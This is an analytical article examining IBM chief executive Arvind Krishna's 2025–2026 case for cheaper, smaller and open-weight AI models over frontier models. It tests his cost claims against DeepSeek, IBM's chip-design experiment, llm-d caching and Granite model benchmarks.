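# Arvind Krishna's case for small, fit-for-purpose AI models over frontier scaling

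## What Krishna argues, and how it changed between 2025 and 2026

Arvind Krishna is the chairman and chief executive of IBM, which sells business software, consulting, cloud computing and mainframes, and invests heavily in quantum computing. He joined the company in 1990, ran its research division, played a central part in its purchase of the open-source software company Red Hat, and became chief executive in April 2020. Since early 2025 he has argued in articles, keynotes and interviews that companies use far more expensive AI than most of their work requires. He says they should run most of that work on cheaper models picked for the task, and that only some of it needs the largest models.

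A language model consists of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and suppliers bill by the token. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and whoever uses the model pays for it with every request. A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and is usually very large and proprietary. An open-weight model, which may be small or very large, has parameters that customers can download and run on their own machines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Krishna uses "fit for purpose" for any model that a company chooses or adapts to do a given task well enough at the lowest cost. His usual example is Granite, IBM's family of language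 models, which IBM releases under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Most Granite models range from under 1 billion to about 34 billion parameters. IBM also sells watsonx.ai, a platform for running and adapting Granite and other companies' models.

### February 2025: DeepSeek as proof

At the end of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled investors in the large American AI companies with R1, a model that seemed to offer similar technology for much less money. Within days, Krishna (2025) argued in *IBM CEO*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, that R1 vindicated his position. Many people had assumed that training a cutting-edge model took over $1 billion and thousands of the latest chips. According to news reports he cited, DeepSeek had used about 2,000 chips and spent around $6 million.

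He drew three conclusions from this. The first was that no law of physics keeps AI expensive. He saw the cost of training and inference as an engineering problem, and expected it to fall as the cost of storage and processing power once did. The second was that AI should not stay in the hands of a few companies, and that universities, research laboratories, civil society and ordinary businesses should build it too. His opposition to licensing AI models fits this view, as does his complaint to the Indian news agency IANS, in *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026), that over-regulation has left Europe without an AI ecosystem. Third, he did not believe that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was "around the corner", or that the future depended on data centres the size of Manhattan.

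The case for cheaper models depends less on the remark about general intelligence than the article's placement of it suggests. A company can sort invoices with a modest model whether or not a far more capable one is coming. The forecast would matter if frontier models became so much better at ordinary work that they were worth the extra cost.

DeepSeek is a weaker example than Krishna suggested. He wrote that it supported what IBM had said all along about "smaller, efficient models", and he told TIME (2025) much the same. But R1 was not small. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3 (Epoch AI, *What went into training DeepSeek R1*), which has 671 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). V3 has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of those parameters, the active ones, for each token. This keeps the computing per token low, but the machines must still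 hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. At one byte each, that is 671 gigabytes, far more than a single AI chip carries.

The $6 million is also a narrow figure, covering only V3's final training run and excluding earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and each trillion took about 180,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips, so the main stage used roughly 2.7 million chip-hours. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, rather than using what it paid for its chips, to get $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which compares the total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. That comparison makes DeepSeek's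 training several times cheaper, perhaps ten times, while Krishna's comparison with $1 billion implies a factor of more than 150.

DeepSeek showed that a company outside the small group of American leaders could train a strong model at comparatively low cost and let anyone download it. This is evidence for efficient engineering and open weights, but not for small models.

### May 2025: models for one task

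Krishna made the case for small size more directly at Think, IBM's annual conference, in Boston in May 2025. His starting point there was data. AI, he said, had not touched 99% of the data that companies hold, and general-purpose models would not unlock it. As ITPro's *There is no law of computer science* reported the keynote, he told companies to build "special purpose models, much smaller", each tailored to one use. He had in mind models of 3, 8, 13 or 20 billion parameters in place of 300 or 500 billion. Such models would be faster, cheaper and just as accurate, and a company could run them wherever it liked. (By this yardstick DeepSeek's model, his proof three months before, was larger than the large ones. Even its active parameters came to nearly twice his upper figure for a small model.)

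The step from unused data to small models needs an argument, since a company can also connect a large model to its files. Krishna supplied one in a session with analysts at the same conference, which AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI* printed at length. "Almost by definition", he said, a model for one domain is a small one. He gave three reasons:

- Cost. A model 100 times the size would, he guessed, take 10,000 times the energy and computing to run. That is too steep. For a conventional design the computing per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so the factor would be nearer 100, though that is still a good reason to avoid needless size.
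- Scarce data. A company worried about corrosion in its pipelines has only so many records of corrosion, and a small data set suits a small model.
- Nothing to gain. If a small model can absorb everything a company knows, a large one adds nothing.

The last two points can also be used to argue for larger models. A company with few records of its own has to rely more on what the model has already learned, and larger models have generally learned more. Whether a small model can handle corrosion reports has to be tested case by case rather than settled by definition.

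Throughout his 2025 argument, Krishna treats small size, open weights and specialisation as one thing, though any of them can occur without the others. DeepSeek's model is open but neither small nor specialised. OpenAI sells a cheap "nano" model but does not release its parameters. A company can fine-tune a very large model for a single job, and a small model can be a generalist. The three properties also have different benefits, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. A smaller model needs less computing for each answer. Open weights let the customer decide where the model runs and avoid depending on one supplier's prices. Specialisation, when it works, improves accuracy on a narrow task. ITPro made a related point about the word "small", noting that Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but only 17 billion active ones, so it can run at a speed and cost close to those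 of a much smaller model.

Krishna expected small models to work alongside large ones, not replace them altogether. In the same session he allowed for "three, four, or a dozen" very large models, mainly for consumer products, where nobody can predict what people will ask. He also expected 10,000 to 20,000 small models inside big companies. He put the idea most briefly in November 2026, when an interviewer from the Indian broadcaster NDTV asked about open-weight and proprietary models. "I think it will be an and," he replied, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*, adding that the open question was the ratio.

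### 2026: the 18-wheeler, and a turn to open weights

Krishna's best-known analogy compares large AI models to an 18-wheeler truck. He used it in June 2026 before a live audience at IBM's Manhattan offices, in the *Masters of Scale* podcast episode "IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI". He said people could take their children to school or go out for milk in an 18-wheeler, but that it is the right vehicle for moving house. Companies, he said, now use the 18-wheeler for everything.

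The comparison is fair when a task's difficulty is clear in advance, as when a parent knows that the school run doesn't need a truck. But a company often cannot tell whether a cheap model can handle a task until it has tried the model, and failed attempts cost money too. Bellio (2026), who writes for IBM, acknowledges in *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* that the savings from a smaller model disappear if its work needs extra corrections, using the example of an assistant that fixes software bugs.

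In the same interview Krishna predicted that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build on, would become commodities within one to three years, so that switching between them would cost very little. He also expected the price per token to go "way up", because suppliers must justify their investments and are currently selling at a loss. But when buyers can switch freely, a seller has trouble raising prices to recover money it has already spent. The two forecasts are compatible only if today's prices are below the running cost, or if enough suppliers drop out first. Krishna does expect suppliers to drop out, as he now saw room for three or four foundation models, down from a dozen. He was also using "commodity" somewhat loosely. At Think 2026 a few weeks earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), he had granted that swapping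 one model for another takes some work, and had advised large companies to keep two or three options open.

In June 2026, Krishna admitted that there was "very little demand" for smaller models or for models that companies run on their own premises, even though he put their running cost at a hundredth of the alternative. In May 2025 he had told the Think audience that the early focus on large models was already waning. Thirteen months later he was predicting that the shift would happen within 24 months, and perhaps not within 12. The low demand means that the market had not yet borne him out, but it does not show that buyers are right, since many were still experimenting and paying prices that Krishna thinks are artificially low.

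Over the rest of 2026, Krishna put less emphasis on small size and more on open weights. In his Think 2026 keynote, which SiliconANGLE's *Something old, something new, something borrowed, something blue* (2026) covers, he recommended mixing very large models with others on a company's own premises, each "where appropriate". He added that companies and countries need AI that nobody else can switch off, a reason that had little to do with price. In August he called the mixture "hybrid AI" in an interview with Millward (2026), *In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'*. Krishna (2026) returned to Fortune that November with *IBM CEO*. In February 2025 he had been impressed by how little it cost to train a model, but now he was worried about how much it cost to run one. He said the world would, for the first time, spend more on running AI than on training it, and that companies had begun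 to ration their employees' use.

Krishna called rationing "a slow way to lose" and proposed better engineering and a better choice of models. He wrote that highly capable open-weight models now exist and that a company can run them on infrastructure it controls. A supplier can withdraw a discount, but savings a company builds into its own infrastructure last. This reasoning doesn't depend on model size. It applies as well to an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters as to a Granite model, so DeepSeek, a poor example for the 2025 argument, would now support Krishna's case. The 2026 argument is easier to defend, but it is also a more modest claim, because a very large open model still needs expensive hardware and people to maintain it. Krishna also doesn't treat all models as interchangeable, since in his chip-design example the more expensive proprietary model produced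 the better design.

### What IBM sells, and whose models it uses

The November article ends with what Krishna calls an AI operating layer, software that sits between a company's data and its models and controls which people and programs may use each model and where each task runs. Fortune printed a notice above the article stating that IBM sells this layer. Some of the surrounding technology is free, including llm-d, an open-source project for running models more efficiently that IBM helped found with Red Hat, Google Cloud, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave (IBM, *llm-d 1.0 Advances Open, Cost-Efficient AI Inference for Production Scale*, 2026). But IBM also rents out the machines needed to run open models. In August 2026 IBM (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to supply computing for open-source models to Together AI, a company that hosts them.

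"We are not a foundation model provider," Krishna said in June 2026, although IBM publishes its own Granite models, which he had recommended on stage a year earlier as cheaper than the alternatives. He seems to have meant that IBM does not depend on selling access to a model of its own. When asked at Think 2026 how investors should judge the company's AI strategy, he answered "software growth". An IBM executive had already described the company as a "control tower" for other firms' models in VentureBeat's *IBM sees enterprise customers are using everything when it comes to AI*, an article about a gateway that lets customers switch between models. The executive said customers liked Anthropic's models for coding, and Granite, Mistral or Llama for fine-tuning on their own data.

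IBM therefore gains if companies use many models and can switch between them easily, and loses if one supplier's frontier model does everything and comes with its own controls. Krishna's products would be worth most if models became commodities, as he forecasts. He had reason to press that forecast in 2026. IBM's shares fell by more than 25% that July after he warned of a weak quarter, which Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO's Letter To Investors Spoke To Deeply Held Leadership Principle*, attributes partly to customers who had moved their spending to data-centre components. IBM's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

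IBM's own products rely on frontier models. In October 2025, IBM announced a partnership with Anthropic to build Claude, Anthropic's family of frontier models, into IBM software, beginning with a programming tool (IBM, 2025). That tool, Bob, went on general sale in April 2026. It sends simple code completions to lighter models and complex tasks to more capable ones. The models it uses include Claude, Mistral's open models, Granite and several specialised fine-tuned models (IBM, 2026). More than 80,000 IBM employees use Bob.

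Bob is hard to reconcile with the headline on Krishna's first Fortune article, that AI "is not about big, proprietary systems". It fits the "and" well, because its software chooses a model for each task, which is more or less the 18-wheeler argument turned into a product. IBM credits Bob with an average productivity gain of 45%, but that figure comes from users' own estimates and does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the lighter models. The announcement does not break down how much of Bob's work goes to each, which would be very useful for assessing Krishna's claim that most business tasks do not need the largest models.

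## What cheaper models save: a chip-design test and a forecast

Over two years, Krishna and IBM have put the saving from cheaper models at between 3 and 100 times. The earliest figure dates from the launch of Granite 3.0 in October 2024. TechRadar's *IBM releases new AI models for businesses* pointed out that IBM did not name the large models it had used for comparison. Krishna gave investors another figure on an earnings call in January 2025, which CIO Dive quoted. The June 2026 figure comes from the podcast interview with the 18-wheeler analogy. That September, Hess (2026) reported a calculation for IBM Research in *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have*. *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, covers a comparison Krishna made in October, and the latest figure is from his own November article in Fortune.

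| Date | Claimed saving | Cheaper option | Dearer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3 to 23 times | Small Granite 3.0 models | Large frontier models, unnamed |
| January 2025 | Up to 30 times | Smaller models | Larger models, unnamed |
| June 2026 | 100 times | Smaller models, or models on a company's own premises | The usual alternative |
| September 2026 | 5 to 10 times per token | A very large open-weight model on rented chips | Commercial suppliers' prices per token |
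| October 2026 | 4 to 10 times per token, at about 90% of the performance | Open-weight models | Frontier models |
| November 2026 | 11.5 times for one design task | An open-weight model | A leading proprietary model |

These figures compare different things. Those from 2024 and January 2025 compare small models with large ones. The October and November 2026 figures compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, regardless of size, and September's compares running a model in-house with paying a supplier. Krishna's "hundredth" in June combined differences in model size and location. The 2026 figures therefore cannot confirm the earlier ones, which nobody outside IBM can check without the names of the larger models.

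The October claim is the easiest to test. Krishna asked why a company should pay ten times more, which fits the lower end of his range. At the upper end, where open-weight models cost 25% as much, it would pay four times more. One outside price falls within the range. ThakiCloud's *GLM-5.2*, a cloud company's blog post relaying a VentureBeat report, puts the cost of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about one-sixth that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

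The "90%" is harder to determine because it depends on the task. In ThakiCloud's figures, GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5 by 62.1 to 58.6 on one demanding programming benchmark and comes within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on another. It was further behind on office work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports results from a benchmark in which AI agents, models that carry out a job over many steps, produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. GLM-5.2 scored 1,266, Opus 4.8 1,356 and Claude Fable 5 1,587. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so dividing one by another doesn't give a percentage of performance. On the usual Elo scale, the gaps mean that graders would prefer GLM-5.2's document to Opus 4.8's a little over a third of the time, and to Fable 5's about one time in seven.

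### The chip-design test

Krishna's most detailed evidence is a test on IBM's own systems, in which an open-weight model powered 3,000 agents at once. One of their tasks was to design hardware for quantum error correction. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and a circuit called a decoder has to identify them from a stream of measurements, quickly enough to keep up with the machine. The open-weight model achieved what Krishna called a 52-fold design speedup for $26. A leading proprietary model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299.

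According to Ivezic (2026), in *AI Chip Design*, the 52-fold "design speedup" refers to the decoder's estimated latency, the delay before it gives an answer. It is therefore a forecast of how fast the circuit would run, not a measurement on a finished chip or of how quickly the engineers finished their work.

IBM's researchers had described the method in *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (2026). High-level synthesis software turns an ordinary program into a circuit. The circuit's speed depends on how the programmer writes the code and on the instructions that go with it, such as running a loop's steps in parallel. An "agent factory" searches for good versions of the program in two stages. It first splits the program into parts, has agents improve each part separately, and uses a standard optimisation technique to pick the combinations that look fastest within a limit on chip area.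 Agents then work on whole designs, looking for improvements that can't be found in the parts alone. The agents have no special training in hardware. With ten agents, the designs in that paper ran on average about seven times as fast as the baseline.

The proprietary model's decoder was 3.9 times as fast as the open one's (204 ÷ 52) and cost 11.5 times as much to design (299 ÷ 26). Krishna's rule, which follows from these ratios, is to use the $26 run while exploring hundreds of early candidates and pay the $299 when finalising the chip. For a team with 300 candidates, running all of them on the proprietary model would cost $89,700. Running them all on the open model and then the best three on the proprietary one would cost $8,697, less than a tenth as much.

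The rule works only if the cheaper model can identify promising candidates. Otherwise, the team may unknowingly discard a design that the better model would have developed into the best one. The agent-factory paper gives some reason to worry about this, since its winning designs often grew out of combinations that had not ranked first after the initial stage. Sending thirty candidates to the better model instead of three would reduce the risk and still cut the bill by about 80%. However, the two results Krishna reports come from separate runs, and he gives no result for searching with the cheaper model and then finishing with the better one.

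For a single design, the example favors the proprietary model. Chip development is expensive, so an extra $273 is a bargain for a circuit nearly four times as fast. The open model reached about a quarter of the proprietary model's speedup, far below 90% of frontier performance. Krishna's argument holds only when there are enough candidates for the saving to matter.

### Which model, and what the $26 covers

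Krishna names neither model. The open one was probably GLM-5.2, which Hess says IBM Research and Red Hat ran on 544 Nvidia H100 chips with the same llm-d software and the same number of agents, up to 3,000. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token. It is larger than DeepSeek's V3, about 22 times the size of the largest Granite models, and too big to fit on a single server. IBM attributes the result to "open frontier models". The test is therefore good evidence for open weights but has no bearing on small models.

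The $26 is an inference cost, and IBM puts the average serving cost at about $0.11 per million tokens. If that rate applies to the decoder task, the agents processed roughly 240 million tokens. Hess calculated the cluster's costs from cloud rental rates, so the $26 probably includes hardware rental for the time the task used. It would not include the cost of the engineers who run the system or of the time the chips sit idle.

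Idle hours could erase the savings. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its training, 544 chips cost about $1,090 an hour, or $26,000 a day. A $26 task therefore uses less than a minute and a half of the whole cluster's time, and IBM can fill the rest of the day with other agents' work. A company that gave the cluster only 9% as much work would pay about as much for each design as IBM paid for the proprietary model, and get a slower circuit. It would do better to rent the open model from a host that charges by the token, but it would then give up the control over prices that Krishna recommends.

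### How caching cuts the bill

Much of the saving comes from not processing the same text twice. At each turn, an agent sends the model its instructions, tool descriptions, the files it has opened and the history so far, followed by a little new material. Hess reports that in 219 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median request contained about 195,000 tokens and produced 317 tokens of output. Of the main-agent requests, 96% repeated at least nine-tenths of an earlier request word for word.

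Before a model can write anything, it has to process this input. For each token, it calculates a set of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. Those numbers depend only on the token and the tokens before it, so if two requests begin with the same 190,000 tokens, the system can store the numbers for that stretch in a cache after the first request and load them for the second. On IBM's systems, 98% of what the agents needed was already in the cache. For a request of 195,000 tokens, that leaves about 3,900 to process.

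A large service has many machines, and the stored numbers are useless if the next request goes to a machine that doesn't hold them. llm-d therefore tracks what each machine has stored and sends every request to the best match. When a chip's memory fills up, llm-d moves stored numbers to the server's cheaper ordinary memory, and it can copy them from another machine when the best match is there. It also uses separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers, so that a long document from one user doesn't delay another user's answer.

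Krishna writes that caching and other techniques for working in parallel let the same hardware handle seven times more work. That is less than the fiftyfold gain that skipping 98% of the reading might suggest, because the model still has to write its answers and use the stored numbers for the whole context as it does so.

The 98% is high but not unusual for agents. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Yuchen Fama described rates often well above 90%. Other work benefits less from reuse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs its own inference benchmarks, contrasts agents' long conversations with single-turn requests, where reuse is not relevant. Sorting invoices is closer to a single-turn request, since every invoice is new and only the instructions repeat. IBM's *Don’t waste your compute* quotes early gains from llm-d of 23% to 200%, depending on the use.

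None of this depends on the model being small. llm-d (2026), the project's own announcement, lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Tesla and the trillion-parameter Kimi K3 at the cloud company DigitalOcean among the models running on the software. Google uses part of llm-d in its commercial AI service, where it raised the share of input found in the cache from 35% to 70%. If anything, caching weakens the case for small models, because it removes most of the reading cost that made a large one expensive for agents. Proprietary suppliers also use caching, and Krishna says every major one now gives a discount for repeated input. His $299 already includes that discount.

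### The cost of a finished task

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses or how often it fails. The more relevant figure for a company is the cost per finished task, which is roughly the cost of one attempt, including checking it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

The cost of checking a model's work can change which model is cheaper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frontier model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open model costs 10 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. If software can detect failures for free, a finished task costs $1.11 on average with the frontier model and 17 cents with the open one. If an employee has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs rise to $6.67 and $8.50, making the open model more expensive. This calculation favors the weaker model because it assumes a second attempt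 is as likely to succeed as the first, when there are some tasks the model will fail every time.

Chip design is a favourable case because the design software estimates each circuit's speed automatically. Many programming tasks with good tests are also favourable. Legal summaries and replies to angry customers are not, so the chip-design figures are a poor guide to what a company would save on such work.

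Krishna says companies should aim for the highest "token yield", the most value per dollar spent, rather than the cheapest token. He notes that a single request can cost from two cents to two dollars, depending on how the system answers it. That hundredfold range is wider than any cost gap between open and proprietary models in his 2026 articles, so controlling how an agent works could save more than changing its model.

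Krishna concedes the objection by using token yield, but he does not explain how to measure that yield. The obvious measure for the chip test is speedup per dollar, which is 2.0 for the open model and 0.7 for the proprietary one. The open model always scores higher on that measure, yet Krishna would pay for the proprietary one at the end. He is surely right to, since a company needs only one design and will make many copies of the final chip. The value comes from what the company does with the result, which each buyer has to judge separately.

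### Eighty per cent of tokens

In November 2026 Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, and he seemed to think three more likely. Large proprietary models would process the other 20%. EconoTimes stressed that the forecast is about tokens, not revenue. Given the price range Krishna cited, a model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of revenue.

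If buyers use 100 tokens and 20 come from frontier models at 1 unit each, those 20 cost 20 units. If open-weight tokens cost 10% as much, the other 80 cost 8 units, and frontier models account for 71% of the 28 units spent. If open-weight tokens cost 25% as much, the 80 cost 20 units and the spending divides evenly. At the 10% price, open-weight models would need 91% of all tokens to account for half the spending. Krishna could be entirely right about usage while OpenAI and Anthropic still took most of the revenue. Buyers would still save money, spending 28 to 40 units instead of the 100 that frontier models alone would cost.

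If token prices go "way up", as he predicted in June, frontier models could take an even larger share of spending. They would take between 67% and 83% if their prices doubled, open-weight prices stayed the same and the 80:20 split held. It is not clear whether prices are rising. Hess refers to "rising per-token costs" but gives no figures, and list prices would not settle the question because they leave out discounts for repeated input. If 98% of an agent's input were cached and the discount were, say, 90%, its user would pay about 12% of the list price for input. The supplier could double that list price and still charge far less for input than it did before the discount existed. Open-weight models also limit how much a supplier can raise prices, at least for work they do as well as frontier models.

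Progress towards 80% will be difficult to measure. The natural method is to add up the traffic of companies that sell tokens, but that would miss models that companies run on their own machines, which is the use Krishna recommends. Hosts of open models do handle a lot of traffic. Together AI reportedly serves around 400 trillion tokens a month, according to The Next Web's *IBM bets $240m on cheap, open-source inference to take on the hyperscalers*. That figure doesn't show Together AI's share of all tokens, and serving that many at the $0.11 per million that IBM reports for its own cluster would cost only about $44 million a month.

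IBM's $240 million August agreement with Together AI covers a large cluster of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on IBM Cloud. Together AI's platform runs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi, all open models from Chinese companies. The Next Web argues that IBM cannot match Amazon, Microsoft or Google in scale and would rather compete on the price of running open models. If Krishna's forecast is right, that business will grow whether or not customers choose Granite.

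## How the Granite models are built to use less computing and energy

Granite is a better place to look for evidence about small models than the chip-design test, which used a very large open-weight model. IBM has released Granite models since 2023. The Granite 3.0 models, released in October 2024, had 2 or 8 billion parameters, and the main Granite language models since then have had at most 32 billion.

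| Version | Released | Parameters | Design | Context length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | October 2025 | 3 billion; 7 billion (1 billion active); 32 billion (9 billion active) | Mostly hybrid | 128,000 tested |
| Granite 4.1 | April 2026 | 3, 8 and 30 billion | Dense transformer | Up to 512,000 for the two larger models |
| Granite 4.2 | August 2026 | 3, 8 and 30 billion | Dense transformer | 128,000, with an extension to 512,000 |

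Context length is how much text a model can take in at once, and 128,000 tokens is about 200 pages. IBM's pages are inconsistent about which Granite 4.2 models have the extended context length. The model card, *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), lists it for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the documentation, *Granite 4.2*, mentions it only for the 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy falls well before the extended limit. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 81% at 64,000 tokens and 71% at 128,000.

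### What a model's size costs

To produce a token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. IBM reported a similar figure in the *IBM Transparency Report*, a questionnaire scored by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Granite 3.1 8B generated 128,000 tokens with 1.9 × 10^15 operations, or about 15 billion per token. That total seems to leave out processing the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers.

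Memory has to hold both the parameters and the context. The 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The context is stored as the same numbers that llm-d caches. Each of Granite 4.2 8B's 40 layers stores 2,048 numbers per token, or about 164 kilobytes per token across the model. A full context of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 21 gigabytes, more than the parameters do. Ten people working on different long documents would each need a separate store.

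The table below compares two Granite models with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) counts among the leading open-weight models of April 2026. The last row assumes chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and excludes the memory needed for context.

| | Granite 4.2 8B | Granite 4.2 30B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion | 397 billion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion | 17 billion |
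| Operations per token | 16 billion | 60 billion | 34 billion |
| Memory for parameters | 16 GB | 60 GB | 794 GB |
| Chips needed to hold them | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Granite 8B needs a fiftieth of Qwen's memory but almost half its computing. Granite 30B is a thirteenth of Qwen's size but needs nearly twice as much computing per token. A small model therefore helps most when a company has one server or light traffic, because the company avoids paying for ten chips that would sit mostly idle. A company with enough traffic to keep those ten chips busy gains much less.

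### Granite 4.0's hybrid design, and why IBM dropped it

Granite 4.0 reduced the memory needed for context. Most language models are transformers, in which every layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention. The stored context therefore grows with every token, and doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba, a newer design, reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary that takes up the same memory after 100,000 tokens as after 100. For each token, it calculates how much of the old summary to keep and what to add, so doubling the input only doubles the work.

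The drawback is that a fixed summary loses detail, while attention can go back to the exact words. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, acknowledge that transformers still have an advantage in learning from examples in a prompt. IBM therefore combined the two designs:

1. A token passes through nine Mamba layers, each of which updates its summary.
2. It then passes through one transformer layer, which compares it with the earlier tokens.
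3. After every layer, the two larger models send the result through a few of their many small "expert" networks. This is the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek also uses. The 3-billion hybrid has a single ordinary network at this point.
4. The pattern repeats until the last layer, where the model predicts the next token.

Only one layer in ten stores context, so the memory needed for context grows about a tenth as fast. With this design, Granite 4.2 8B would need about 2 gigabytes for a full context instead of 21.

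IBM's figure of over 70% less memory applies to long inputs with several sessions running at once. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an internal IBM test in which the 7-billion-parameter hybrid model used 15 gigabytes, a sixth of what the older Granite 3.3 8B needed. The older model therefore used about 90 gigabytes, of which its parameters took up at most 16, so most of the rest must have held context. For one short question, the hybrid would need roughly 14 gigabytes and the older model 16, so the hybrid would save little memory.

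IBM returned to dense transformers in Granite 4.1 and kept them in 4.2. According to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, the new dense 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat the 32-billion-parameter hybrid on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and tool use. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* says the simpler design is also more flexible for fine-tuning. For 4.2, IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* cites "broad compatibility", an advantage because most software for running models was written for transformers.

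IBM gave up a memory saving that it doesn't discuss in these announcements. Assuming the two models have similar attention layers, the dense 8-billion-parameter model needs about 37 gigabytes of memory for one full-length session, and the 32-billion-parameter hybrid needs about 66. With three or more such sessions at once, the hybrid needs less. So the change suits a company that asks short questions, but one with many people querying long documents might prefer the older design.

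With Granite 4.2, IBM also reversed a second choice that had saved computing. It had promoted 4.1 as a model that answers without long chains of reasoning, which kept its token use low and predictable. Four months later, 4.2 writes out its reasoning by default, though customers can shorten it or turn it off. Each token of reasoning takes as much computing as a token of the answer. The research firm Artificial Analysis tests models independently, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Granite 4.2 3B* reports that the smallest model wrote 58.3 million tokens during its tests, against a median of 34.7 million for similar models. The firm's *Granite 4.2 8B* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model takes 36 seconds to begin its answer, compared with a median of about 7 seconds.

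### Are small models as accurate?

At Think 2025, Krishna based his claim of equal accuracy on internal IBM tests of small models tuned to narrow fields. TheCUBE Research's *Real-Time Breaking Analysis* says that IBM has not published its benchmarking data. Because the claim is about tuned models, scores for Granite as downloaded cannot refute it, but they do show how the models perform before a customer tunes them.

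Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Granite 4.2 8B scores 5, half the median of 10 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model also scores 5, above the median of 3 for models its size. The 30-billion-parameter model scores 5.5, according to Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B*, only half a point more than the 8B model despite having nearly four times the parameters.

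Frontier models score far higher than Granite on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, GPT-5.2 led with 51 (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B* (2026) listed that Granite model at 14.7 in May 2026. The scores may come from slightly different versions of the index, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much, and frontier models have improved since then.

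The results by skill are more useful to a buyer. In Opper's listing, Granite 4.2 30B scores 64% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 2% on a test of running business software and 0% on two tests of long programming jobs. IBM's model card gives a similar 66% for GPQA, so IBM's figures aren't inflated where the two sources overlap. IBM also reports 57% on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing real software bugs. Granite's low index score comes largely from newer, harder tests in which an agent has to complete a whole job.

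Kate Soule, who manages the Granite models at IBM, told the company's magazine that some complex reasoning will always "need much bigger models" and that Granite is for "bread-and-butter enterprise skills". But Granite makes many mistakes even at those. On τ³-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the model card lists an average of 62% for the 30-billion-parameter model. IBM's product page lists 68% for both it and the 8-billion-parameter model. A company using either model would need a way to catch the failures.

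Other developers get better performance from models of a similar size. Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, and in blind comparisons by human raters it performed as well as much larger open models, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Borrowed Geometry* puts it within about 10 Elo points of models roughly ten times its size, so raters would prefer the larger model's answer only slightly more than half the time. But people rating chat answers may not notice errors that would ruin a long task.

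Testing Krishna's claim requires comparing small models tuned for a task with large ones. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) did this for extracting structured information from contracts, a task that many companies have. It used F1, a score that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items the model finds; a perfect score is 1. The small model, trained on this kind of work, scored 0.812 when averaged across categories and 0.842 when all items were pooled. It beat every frontier model in the study and cost 78% to 97% less to run, which is close to what Krishna described.

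Whether a small model wins depends partly on which model it is compared with. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) compared a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model with two commercial models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. The small model scored 0.812, just above GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806 and below Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.846. Detecting anxiety isn't a business task, but it is similar to sorting customer complaints.

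*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the open-weight Llama 3.3, which at 70 billion parameters is larger than any Granite model. On questions about manuals, GPT-4o cost more per request but less overall, because its higher accuracy left people with less to check and correct. Llama's accuracy became competitive when the system looked up relevant passages and added them to the prompt.

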